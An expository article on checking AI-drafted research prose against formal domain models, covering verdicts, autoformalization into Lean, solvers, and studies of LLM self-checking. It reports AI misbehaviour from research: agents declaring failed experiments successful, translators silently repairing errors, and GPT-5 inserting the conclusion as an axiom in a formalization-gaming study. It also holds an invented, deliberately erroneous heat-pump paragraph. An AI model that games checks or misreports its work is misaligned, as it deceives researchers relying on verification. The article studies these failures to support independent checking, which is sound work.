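# Using formal domain models to check AI-assisted scientific writing

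## What it means to check a research text against a formal model

A formal domain model is an explicit description of a subject, in logic, equations or code, from which a machine can compute consequences. Examples include a set of equations for heat loss from a house and a statistical model of how survey answers vary. Scientists have built such descriptions into software since the 1960s, when DENDRAL, a Stanford program, combined explicit chemical knowledge with a search procedure to work out the structure of molecules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this history from DENDRAL to Adam, a laboratory robot that held its background knowledge of yeast biology in logic and selected experiments to decide between rival hypotheses.

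The same kind of model also has a more modest use, finding statements in a research text that cannot be true if the model is correct. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, now draft a good deal of scientific prose, which reads well whether or not it is right. A checker separate from the language model takes each claim, meaning a statement that a reader could judge on its own, translates it into the terms of the formal model and computes whether it is consistent with that model.

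Here is an invented example. A language model has drafted this paragraph from a researcher's notes on a trial of heat pumps, for which some households had the offer of a subsidy:

> (1) We followed 28 households for two winters. (2) Every household offered the subsidy fitted a heat pump, so households not offered it did not. (3) Heat pumps, like other combustion heaters, use less fuel in mild weather. (4) At −3 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the pumps delivered 14 units of heat per unit of electricity. (5) Comfort, rated by all 28 households in whole numbers from 1 to 7, averaged 5.19. (6) It was higher in homes offered the subsidy, t(26) = 2.20, p = .01, so the subsidy raised comfort. (7) Electricity use fell by 12% in the second winter. (8) Earlier trials found the same. (9) Indoor temperature was logged every ten minutes.

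Several sentences in the text are wrong, but a hurried reader would find little to object to. The terms sound right, the numbers have the usual precision, and the sentences follow the order of a real results section.

### Why another reading is not enough

A sentence can contradict another sentence, an equation or a file of measurements, and how polished it is doesn't show whether it does. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) point out in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that AI answers have the same confident tone whether they are right or wrong, so a researcher has to derive each result again before relying on it. In their view, AI-assisted research is now limited by the effort this takes, and no longer by the effort of producing results.

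Reviewers used to be able to judge a paper's quality partly by its style. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the wording of 2.1 million preprint abstracts to estimate which had been written with help from a language model. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex prose (longer sentences, longer words) were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue. Among papers with such signs, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The data stop in June 2024, the detection method makes mistakes, publication is a rough measure of merit, and the correlation doesn't show what caused what. Still, even with models that are now old, complex prose had stopped being a useful sign of quality.

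A language model asked to check its own text for errors tends to repeat them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without knowing whose they were, and its odds of accepting one were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the first answer and asking for a new solution did not help much, because in 79.0% of cases the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. These were small open models working on images, so the figures do not carry over to the strongest systems or to prose.

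The same pattern appears in scientific programming. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 runs in which AI agents (models that can run code and revise their work) submitted wrong engineering code after checking it themselves. In 28.5% of the runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as the code, so the code passed them.

A panel of different models looks safer, but its members may not be independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To measure how much the panel was really worth, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

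n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, φ is zero and nine judges count as nine votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how correlated errors inflate grades. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer, and the inflation is worst for models from the judge's own provider.

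Some evidence points the other way. Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and people also disagree on the task they were given. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three stronger models and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether that is reassuring depends on how often the models err. Two independent judges who each get a tenth of the items wrong would share about 5% of their combined errors, so an overlap of 16% could still be well above chance. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how even the same model can improve on its own work by concentrating on one claim, comparing several attempts, looking up a source or redoing a calculation. Looking up a source and redoing a calculation both add evidence from outside the first attempt.

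AI reviewers catch many errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, from shifted decimals to reversed conclusions, and ran twelve review systems on them. The best system on astrophysics papers found 70.6% of the errors, and the best on machine learning papers found 81.1%. But three leading models given a one-sentence request for a referee report found 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors. An AI reviewer's objection is therefore worth following up, but its agreement is weak evidence that a claim is right.

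### Separating the proposer from the checker

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on certified correctness, call self-verification circular because a model that checks its own output applies the same learned patterns that produced it. They propose that a neural network generate an answer and a fixed program, the verifier, test it against written constraints. The system returns the answer if it passes. Otherwise, the verifier reports the specific violation, such as two cells in row 3 of a Sudoku holding the same digit, and the network tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional solver finds a valid answer by search.

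This system returns an answer only if it passes the verifier or comes from the solver, so no answer breaks a constraint, however poor the network is. In the Sudoku example, the best purely neural method broke the rules in about 10.5% of puzzles unlike those it was trained on. Adding a verifier and solver would reduce that to zero. Better networks would lower the 10.5%, but the argument for checking each answer would still hold, because a high average score does not show which answers are wrong.

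Kong and colleagues insist that the check be compulsory, because a model with optional tools may answer without calling them, or call them and ignore the result. Zubeldia and colleagues observed something similar with Claude Code, an AI coding agent that could run calculations and fetch papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no scripts and found 28.8% of the planted astrophysics errors. With long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%, but it still never fetched a cited paper. A rival system that forces retrieval found 46.7% of the astrophysics citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature well.

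The argument has limits, and Kong and colleagues state most of them. It applies where someone can write the constraints down, where checking takes little work compared with solving, and where a violation does real harm. A research text meets these conditions in some places. For example, there are hard constraints on a reported percentage but none on the novelty of an idea. Sudoku also has a complete set of rules and a solver that can always supply the right grid, while no program can supply the true sentence about a trial when the drafted one fails. Only the first half of the design carries over to writing, which is that the proposer does not decide whether its own proposal passes.

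Philosophy of science has an older version of the same division. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, how the idea stands up to scrutiny. A chemist, for example, may get the idea for a structure from a dream. On this view, it matters little that nobody can trace how a language model came to write a sentence, as long as the case for the sentence does not depend on trusting the model. That condition is easy to miss. Trehan and Chopra (2026) ran four automated research projects for *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, and their agents declared success after experiments that had plainly failed. The evaluating agent had read reports from the agent that ran the experiments, and Trehan and Chopra recommend checking the raw logs.

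### From sentence to verdict

The procedure for checking a text is the same for every kind of formal model. Suppose the heat-pump draft also contained the sentence "Fifteen households were offered the subsidy and fifteen were not." The checker picks out the claim, and a person or an AI system translates it into the model's language, a step called formalization. If *a* is the number of households with an offer and *b* the number without, the claim becomes *a* = 15 and *b* = 15. The model contains a rule that every household belongs to exactly one of the two groups and a fact that there are 28 households, so *a* + *b* = 28. Computing the sum from the claim gives 15 + 15 = 30, so the claim contradicts the model.

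The result of a check is a verdict, and there are three:

- Contradicted: no possible case makes the model and the claim true together.
- Consistent: at least one case does, and the model has rules that could have excluded the claim.
- Unresolved: the checker cannot decide, because the model has no terms for the claim, the text leaves out a needed value, or the computation does not finish.

A claim is consistent with a formal model if both are true in at least one possible case. "Fourteen households were offered the subsidy and fourteen were not" and "ten were and eighteen were not" are both consistent with the model, although at most one can be true of the trial. Consistency is therefore much weaker than proof, which requires that no case make the model true and the claim false. "Many households were offered the subsidy" can't be checked until someone decides how many count as "many". The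 same logic applies to a simulation or a statistical model, but there the question is usually whether a reported value falls within the range the model allows.

Systems that compare claims with published papers use a similar set of three labels. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses support, contradict and not enough evidence. "Support" is stricter than "consistent" because the passage must give evidence for the claim, not just be compatible with it.

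A checker's coverage is the share of a text's claims that it resolves. Coverage should be reported with any count of errors found, because a checker that resolves two claims in a hundred will report very few contradictions, even if the text contains many. The verdicts also depend on faithful translation, which means that each formal statement has the same meaning as the original sentence. If a sentence is mistranslated, the verdict is sound for the formal statement but may be wrong for the sentence.

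Revising a text to resolve a contradiction can go wrong. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents performing computer tasks. The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases, and when a check signalled an error, it was right 92.65% of the time, but they repaired only about half of the errors they detected. In prose, a writer can also remove a contradiction by making the sentence vaguer. Writing "about half the households were offered the subsidy" may stop the checker from reporting an error even though nobody has found the actual number. The error may also be in the model or the translation, in which case the sentence should stay as it was.

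### Four questions that sound like one

Checking a research text can mean at least four things. For example, a model might have a single equation, in which a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. When it is 20 °C inside and −3 °C outside, the difference is 23 degrees, so the house loses 4,600 watts. A draft concludes that a 4,000-watt heater cannot keep the house at 20 °C.

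The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation alone, because people, ovens and sunshine also heat a house. It follows once the draft adds the premise that the heater is the only source of warmth. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions, would reject the argument until someone wrote that premise down.

A valid argument can still contain a calculation error. If a program loses the minus sign in front of the 3, it computes a difference of 17 degrees and a loss of 3,400 watts, which makes the heater look big enough. Engineers call checking for such errors verification and distinguish it from validation. NAFEMS's *verification and validation*, a guide from an association of simulation engineers, describes verification as asking "did we solve the equations right?" and validation as asking "did we solve the right equations?".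 It divides verification into testing whether the software implements its equations correctly and estimating the numerical error in the particular run.

Validation checks whether the model fits the world, which can be done only with measurements. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines the test as whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the tolerance depends on the intended use. The conclusion about the heater would still hold if the true heat loss were 300 watts below the prediction, but not if it were 700 watts below.

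Medvedev and colleagues give an example in which it is easy to overlook that a valid argument can rest on a model that doesn't fit. Someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50 and wants to know the probability that the next ball is black. In similar boxes, the black fraction averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer requires a prior, an assumption about how such boxes vary. With a common choice, the beta distribution, the probability is 0.84 if the 0.1 describes the process that fills the boxes, and about 0.82 if it describes the finished boxes. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either number. A person has to decide which reading suits the actual boxes, so their system divides the work between an AI agent that proposes assumptions, a scientist who approves or rejects them, and Lean, which checks the reasoning. On four small problems, the scientist had to read between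 16 and 97 lines of proofs that were 115 to 428 lines long.

The last question is whether the model applies to this case. The figure of 200 watts may come from careful measurements of insulated brick terraces and describe them very well, while the houses in the draft are draughty bungalows. NAFEMS warns that every new geometry or load brings new assumptions that need testing. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), on machine learning in fundamental physics, likewise calls for checks that establish where a trained model can be trusted, but classes them as "verification". Readers can't tell from that word alone which of the four questions someone has answered.

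### What the nine sentences need

No single checker can handle the heat-pump paragraph. Sentence 1 gives a headcount that later sentences rely on, so it has to be checked against them. Sentence 2 infers one statement from another, which requires a check of the logic. Sentence 3 places heat pumps in a category, and checking that requires an ontology, a machine-readable list of the kinds of things in a field and the rules relating them. The ratio in sentence 4 has to be checked against physics, and the average in sentence 5 with whole-number arithmetic. Sentence 6 makes three claims: a difference between groups, a test result and a cause. The causal claim depends on identification, the assumptions under which data can reveal a causal effect. Checking sentence 7 requires the meter readings and the provenance of the 12%, meaning the record of which data and which computation produced it. Sentence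 8 has to be checked against the earlier trials.

None of these checks can establish whether sentence 9 is true. Ten minutes is an ordinary interval for a temperature logger. No law of physics or statistics rules it out, no other number in the paragraph depends on it, and results from earlier trials can't establish what happened in these 28 homes. If the language model made the sentence up, it would be published with nothing to distinguish it from the sentences around it.

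## Translating a sentence into a form a machine can check

A checker can't work on the heat-pump paragraph until a person or program has faithfully formalized its claims. Researchers call this autoformalization when a program does it. Most of their work translates mathematics into Lean. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) surveys translation into first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". It also lists uses in legal reasoning and in detecting fallacies.

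### From prose to a formal statement

Sentence 6 of the draft reads: "It was higher in homes offered the subsidy, t(26) = 2.20, p = .01, so the subsidy raised comfort." The translator first splits it into three claims: a difference, a test result and a cause. The translator has to keep the word "so", because it presents the causal claim as a conclusion from the other two, and a check of the logic would test that step. Asides can also contain claims. "Like other combustion heaters", in sentence 3, asserts that a heat pump is a combustion heater. The translator also has to keep each claim's conditions, because "use less fuel" is a broader claim than "use less fuel in mild weather".

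Next come references and vague words. "It" means comfort, which sentence 5 describes as a rating from 1 to 7. "Higher" could compare averages or medians, and the t-test points to averages. The translator then chooses symbols: O for the set of households with an offer, N for the set without, and c(h) for the rating that household h gave. The claim about comfort becomes:

(sum of c(h) over O) / |O| > (sum of c(h) over N) / |N|

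Here |O| is the number of households in O.

The last step is to check that the statement is well formed, meaning that every symbol has a definition and every function is applied to the right kind of object. For example, c(subsidy) fails because c takes a household and returns the rating it gives, and a subsidy is not a household. Lean checks this when it compiles a file, and a statement can pass without a proof.

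Wrong translations often pass as well. If the translator swaps O and N, the formula is still well formed but has the opposite meaning. Omissions are harder to spot. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that language models sometimes leave part of a sentence unformalized. A request to a simulator can also be well formed but wrong, for instance if the indoor temperature ends up in the field for the outdoor one.

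### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose the draft also contained the sentence "Most households fitted a heat pump." Suppose all 12 households with the offer fitted a pump, as did one of the 16 without it. Even if "most" means "more than half", the sentence doesn't specify which households to count. If it is about all 28 households in the trial, the formal version requires twice the number with a pump to exceed 28. Thirteen fitted one, and 26 > 28 is false, so the claim contradicts the model. If it is about only the households with the offer, the comparison is 24 > 12, which is true, so the claim is consistent with the model.

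"Or" is ambiguous too. If a home kept its boiler and also bought an electric heater, the sentence "Each home kept its boiler or bought an electric heater" is true only if "or" allows both.

Language models used to be poor at spelling out such alternatives. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts to disambiguate a sentence and 90% of those written by people. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one still can't determine which households an author had in mind.

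A system can write several formal versions of a sentence and compare them. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for software specifications, where a mismatch in meaning between two versions of a requirement suggests that the requirement is ambiguous. *Safe Autoformalization* orders the versions by logical implication to bracket the intended reading between a stronger statement and a weaker one.

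When one reading of a sentence implies another, we may not need to ask the author which was meant. If the weaker reading contradicts the model, so does the stronger one. Suppose "most" of the 28 households could mean either "more than half" or "at least 90%". With 13 pumps in 28 homes, "more than half" is false, so "at least 90%" is false too. Neither reading of "households" implies the other, so someone has to ask the author.

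### Statements that compile and mean something else

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a translation error that is easy to miss. A textbook states that any nonempty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An AI agent translated this almost word for word, and one of three human reviewers gave the translation full marks. But the formal statement is false, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the statement but does not contain the identity. A checker would have reported an error in the textbook, even though the original sentence was correct.

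Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations compile but have the wrong meaning by giving eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Every system had more translations compile than pass, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The best system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read compiler errors, had the widest gap. Of its translations, 198 compiled and 131 passed. Three reviewers examined the other 67, and a majority confirmed that 54 were mistranslations, so at least 27% of the agent's compiled translations had the wrong meaning.

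Much of this was due to access to compiler errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 statements, of which 45 passed. With compiler errors as its only tool, it compiled 203, of which 127 passed. The feedback helped overall, but the number of translations that compiled and failed rose from 9 to 76. An agent that sees only error messages can make them go away by changing what the statement means. Translations that took many steps were also less likely to pass. When the agents had this feedback, 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps passed, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

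Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled at the first attempt for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. Two other AI reviewers examined the 54 rejections and attributed only four to the translators. These results are encouraging, but the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it reviewed its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

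The result also changes how to read a rejection. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of right ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct translations and misses 10% of wrong ones. When 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but when 1% are wrong, only 8% are. With a very good translator, then, most rejections will be false alarms.

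Harder material gives worse results. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) audited three AI-written formalizations of advanced mathematics. One was the paper's own, in which agents running on Claude models formalized a textbook on differential equations. The others were the released output of two earlier projects, M2F and RepoProver. A language model checked whether each formal statement implied its English source. The check failed for 42% of 95 statements from the paper's own project, 25% of 1,864 from M2F and 18% of 1,438 from RepoProver. The paper's own project had still passed the usual checks, which look for gaps in proofs and added axioms.

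Many of the mismatches were of recognisable types. One textbook definition introduced three quantities, but the Lean version defined only one of them. Other theorems gained extra assumptions. A result about matrices of any size became seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. They found the other two too strict, so 42% is probably somewhat high. For M2F, nearly all the "source" text consisted of descriptions that M2F had written itself, so the 25% mostly measures self-consistency. Meek and colleagues think their own project did worst because Mathlib contains so little numerical analysis. No library of agreed definitions exists for heat pump trials.

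### Rewording and silent repair

A faithful translator should produce an equivalent statement when only the wording changes, and a different one when the claim changes. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) tested the effect of rewording with 60 fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They reworded 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 competition problems and ran seven models, from GPT-5.4 to small specialist translators. The formal statements before and after rewording were provably equivalent in 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. Most of the inconsistency came from code that did not compile, and when both versions compiled, they usually matched.

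Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the appendix. Failures to compile counted as inconsistent, so consistency above 50% would require both versions to compile in more than half of the pairs, but the appendix reports at most 21% for the general-purpose models. The pattern matters more for a checker than the exact rates. A claim that fails to compile is left unresolved, which lowers coverage but doesn't mislead anyone.

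The results for changes of content are more worrying. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to mathematical problems and their written proofs, many of which introduced an error. For example, where a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the edited version might have 2x = 16. A faithful translator would keep 2x = 16 and leave Lean to reject the step. The seven models they tested mostly failed to carry such edits over, and often restored the original. Four of the seven were fairly small models trained to prove theorems, which may be part of the reason.

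Correcting errors during translation is about the worst fault a translator can have when the goal is to find them, because the errors disappear before the check begins. If sentence 4 of the draft gives "14 units of heat" for a heat pump and the translator writes 4, a more usual figure, the physics will pass the check.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most prominent argument about faithfulness concerns a theorem that is not in doubt. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The result settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, and Lean has checked it, as Quanta Magazine reported. OpenAI also published a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that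 the Lean proof does not show that the prose proof is correct, though they do not claim that the prose is wrong.

An AI system can produce a Lean proof from a written one by revising the Lean version, with the prose as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Even if someone has translated the theorem correctly, nothing in this process compares the written argument with the Lean one. If the prose contains a mistake, the system can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by departing from the prose.

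Bastounis and colleagues give a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance of that proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

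The Navier–Stokes files contain two mismatches between the prose proof and the Lean proof. The prose states an estimate that controls m derivatives of one function by m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The prose also bounds a term involving pressure by a single quantity, while the Lean version needs a second quantity and uses a different argument. Neither mismatch undermines the final theorem, because the Lean proof relies on its own versions of these statements. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean proof as confirmation. Similarly, finding a valid argument for a paper's conclusion doesn't verify the argument the paper gives.

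The same work contains a theorem about ambiguity, which Bastounis and colleagues summarize by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". Translation can go wrong even with an everyday sentence such as "The first pump failure came within ten nights", which assumes that a pump failed. Lean's standard operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. If no pump ever failed, a careless translation reduces to "0 is at most 10", which Lean can prove.

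In the mathematical version, an author has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, the author defines n_e as the smallest n for which the equation p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n_e + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if n_e doesn't exist, r is undefined and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9 and the list contains all such polynomials, no algorithm can decide for every e whether n_e exists, even with an oracle that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. More elaborate definitions give problems at every higher level of difficulty.

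The theorem assumes a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a statement that none is possible, and that is right about every case in an infinite family. It also assumes that a translation is faithful only if the object in question exists. Ordinary cases can be far easier. In the example from Bastounis and colleagues, the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve, so n_e clearly doesn't exist. Similarly, we can find out whether a pump failed by checking the maintenance log.

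The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may return "unresolved", or to one that states the assumption explicitly, as in "At least one pump failed, and the first failure came within ten nights." This translation asserts something the author only took for granted, but if no pump failed, the check now reports a contradiction. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but the experiments are better evidence of how often a real one will be wrong.

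### Do models cheat?

The errors so far could all be accidental. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for mistranslations that allow a proof to succeed when a faithful translation would not. They call this formalization gaming and define it by its effect, so they don't have to guess at the model's intentions.

In one study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion to prove or refute. The models had to write their own axioms, so no library prevented them from choosing convenient ones. In some runs they had to prove a specified answer, whether or not it was right, and in others they also received a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

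When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, 87% to 99% of its outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when the specified answer was wrong. In 124 cases, a proof compiled but gave a wrong answer, and an AI judge found the translation faithful in 95 of them. Unfaithful translations made up 34.7% of the wrong answers with the hint and 16.0% without it, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

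Kim and colleagues tried locking the translation before the proof begins, but this mostly moved the errors to the proof stage. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an axiom at that stage, although it was supposed to leave the translation unchanged. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the new axiom was the conclusion it had to prove. A simple comparison of the translation and proof files catches this, and a program could reject any proof whose axioms have changed.

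DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the translation. Its errors were already in the first version, so comparing it with a later one would not reveal them. In one problem from the runs without separate stages, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the AI judge missed the error. Separating the translator from the prover therefore protects a good translation from later tampering but doesn't correct one that was wrong from the start. Both models date from 2025, and the finding that they did not game the task depends on the judge's ability to notice gaming.

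### Checking the translation

One common test is to translate the formal statement back into English. A second model, given only the formal statement, does the translation, and a judge compares the result with the original sentence. Meek and colleagues ran this test alongside their direct comparison. The two methods found almost the same overall rates of mismatch (40%, 26% and 19%) but disagreed on between 22% and 27% of individual statements. Back-translation is therefore better for estimating how many translations are wrong than for identifying which ones. It can also miss an error. The matrix statement would probably come back as "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook, because the problem is in the library's definition of an inverse.

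If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove that the new translation and the trusted one imply each other. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a system for translating theorems and proofs, uses such two-way proofs to measure whether a translation has the right meaning.

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) object in *SemantEq* that this counts unrelated statements as equivalent. For example, Mathlib can prove that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Each statement therefore implies the other, since a prover can prove either one without using the other. Better provers make this problem worse, and it would also arise outside mathematics. Once a model contains the headcount and the heat-loss equation from the first section, "there were 28 households" and "the house loses 4,600 watts" are equivalent relative to that model.

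They restrict the steps that such a proof may take, for example to rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. On 100 pairs of statements that differ in meaning, chosen as a hard test, an earlier method called BEq+ accepted 54 and theirs accepted none. On a standard test set, their method recognized only 65.6% of the matching pairs, so a failure to prove equivalence is weak evidence that two statements differ. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) agrees that logical equivalence is too coarse and proposes a relation that also accounts for the role of each part. Both approaches need a trusted version to compare with, and neither can detect an error in that version. A newly drafted research paragraph has no trusted version.

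The remaining option is to rely on human judgement. When DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had translated the problems by hand. But people also make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of outputs from another system, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases, and checks in Lean later showed that majorities had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the study.

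Volume is also a problem. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into some 500,000 lines of Lean. The project used mostly other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. One Lean user looked at a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements done, and could not find a statement without a fatal error.

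Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reviewer needs to read only the final statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions. Comparing the original sentence with the formula phrase by phrase makes omissions easier to find. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built a test set on this principle, with 4,982 links between phrases in 460 items, and recorded the context and assumptions that each item depends on.

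Trying an extreme case also helps. The zero matrix exposes the faulty translation from the textbook, and a winter without failures exposes the faulty one about the pumps. For "most households fitted a heat pump", the reviewer also has to know the trial to tell whether the author meant all 28 households or the 12 with an offer.

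## Logic solvers and proof assistants

Sentence 2 of the draft reads, "Every household offered the subsidy fitted a heat pump, so households not offered it did not." The word "so" presents the second claim as a consequence of the first. A solver, which is a program that searches for a case where a set of logical or arithmetical statements are all true, can test that step.

### Searching for a counterexample

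An inference is valid if no possible case makes its premises true and its conclusion false. To test an inference, a checker gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If the solver finds a case that satisfies them all, that case is a counterexample and the inference is invalid. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the inference is valid.

For sentence 2, let O(h) mean that household h had an offer and F(h) that it fitted a pump. The solver receives two statements:

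- Premise: for every household h, if O(h) then F(h).
- Negated conclusion: for some household h, O(h) is false and F(h) is true.

The premise restricts only households with an offer, so the solver can satisfy both statements by choosing a household without one and setting F(h) to true. The counterexample is a household that bought a heat pump without the subsidy. Logicians call this faulty inference denying the antecedent.

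An invalid inference can still have a true conclusion. If none of the 16 households without an offer bought a pump, the second half of the sentence is true, but it doesn't follow from the first. The author could replace "so" with "and" and cite the installation records. If one of the 16 did buy a pump, as in the earlier example about "most households", the conclusion is also false.

A second search, for a case in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, gives the checker more information. The two searches have four possible outcomes:

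| Can the premises and the claim be true together? | Can the premises be true and the claim false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The claim is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them |
| Yes | No | The claim follows from the premises |
| No | Yes | The claim contradicts the premises |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

Sentence 2 belongs in the top row. A checker that looked only for contradictions would pass it.

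With 28 households and two yes-or-no facts about each, there are 2⁵⁶ possible cases, or about 72 quadrillion. Solvers avoid listing them all by fixing one fact, working out what it forces the others to be, and ruling out a whole group of cases whenever they reach a conflict. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle arithmetic, such as *a* + *b* = 28. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate arguments and SMT solvers to look for fallacies in them. A solver can still run out of time, which leaves the verdict unresolved.

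### Missing premises

Most real arguments leave some premises or conclusions unstated, as Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2026) point out in *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic*. For example, "The heat pumps ran all winter, so the homes used electricity" is formally invalid without the premise that heat pumps run on electricity. A checker that tested only what is stated would therefore reject many good arguments.

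A language model can propose the missing premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) had DeepSeek v3.2 write one, two or three intermediate steps between a premise and a claim, which other programs then translated into logic. For comparison, the model also wrote premises that contradicted the claim or left it unsupported.

Adding a missing premise can also hide an error. Sentence 2 becomes valid if the model adds "Only households offered the subsidy fitted a heat pump". But this premise, "if F(h) then O(h)", is logically equivalent to the conclusion, "if not O(h) then not F(h)", so the conclusion now follows without the reason given in the draft. A program can detect this by deleting each premise in turn and running the solver again. Medvedev and colleagues describe related work, *Autoformalizing Argumentative Material Inferences* (Quan, Gubelmann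 and Freitas, 2026), which reconstructs the missing assumptions and tests whether a proof needs the premise it cites.

### What a proof assistant checks

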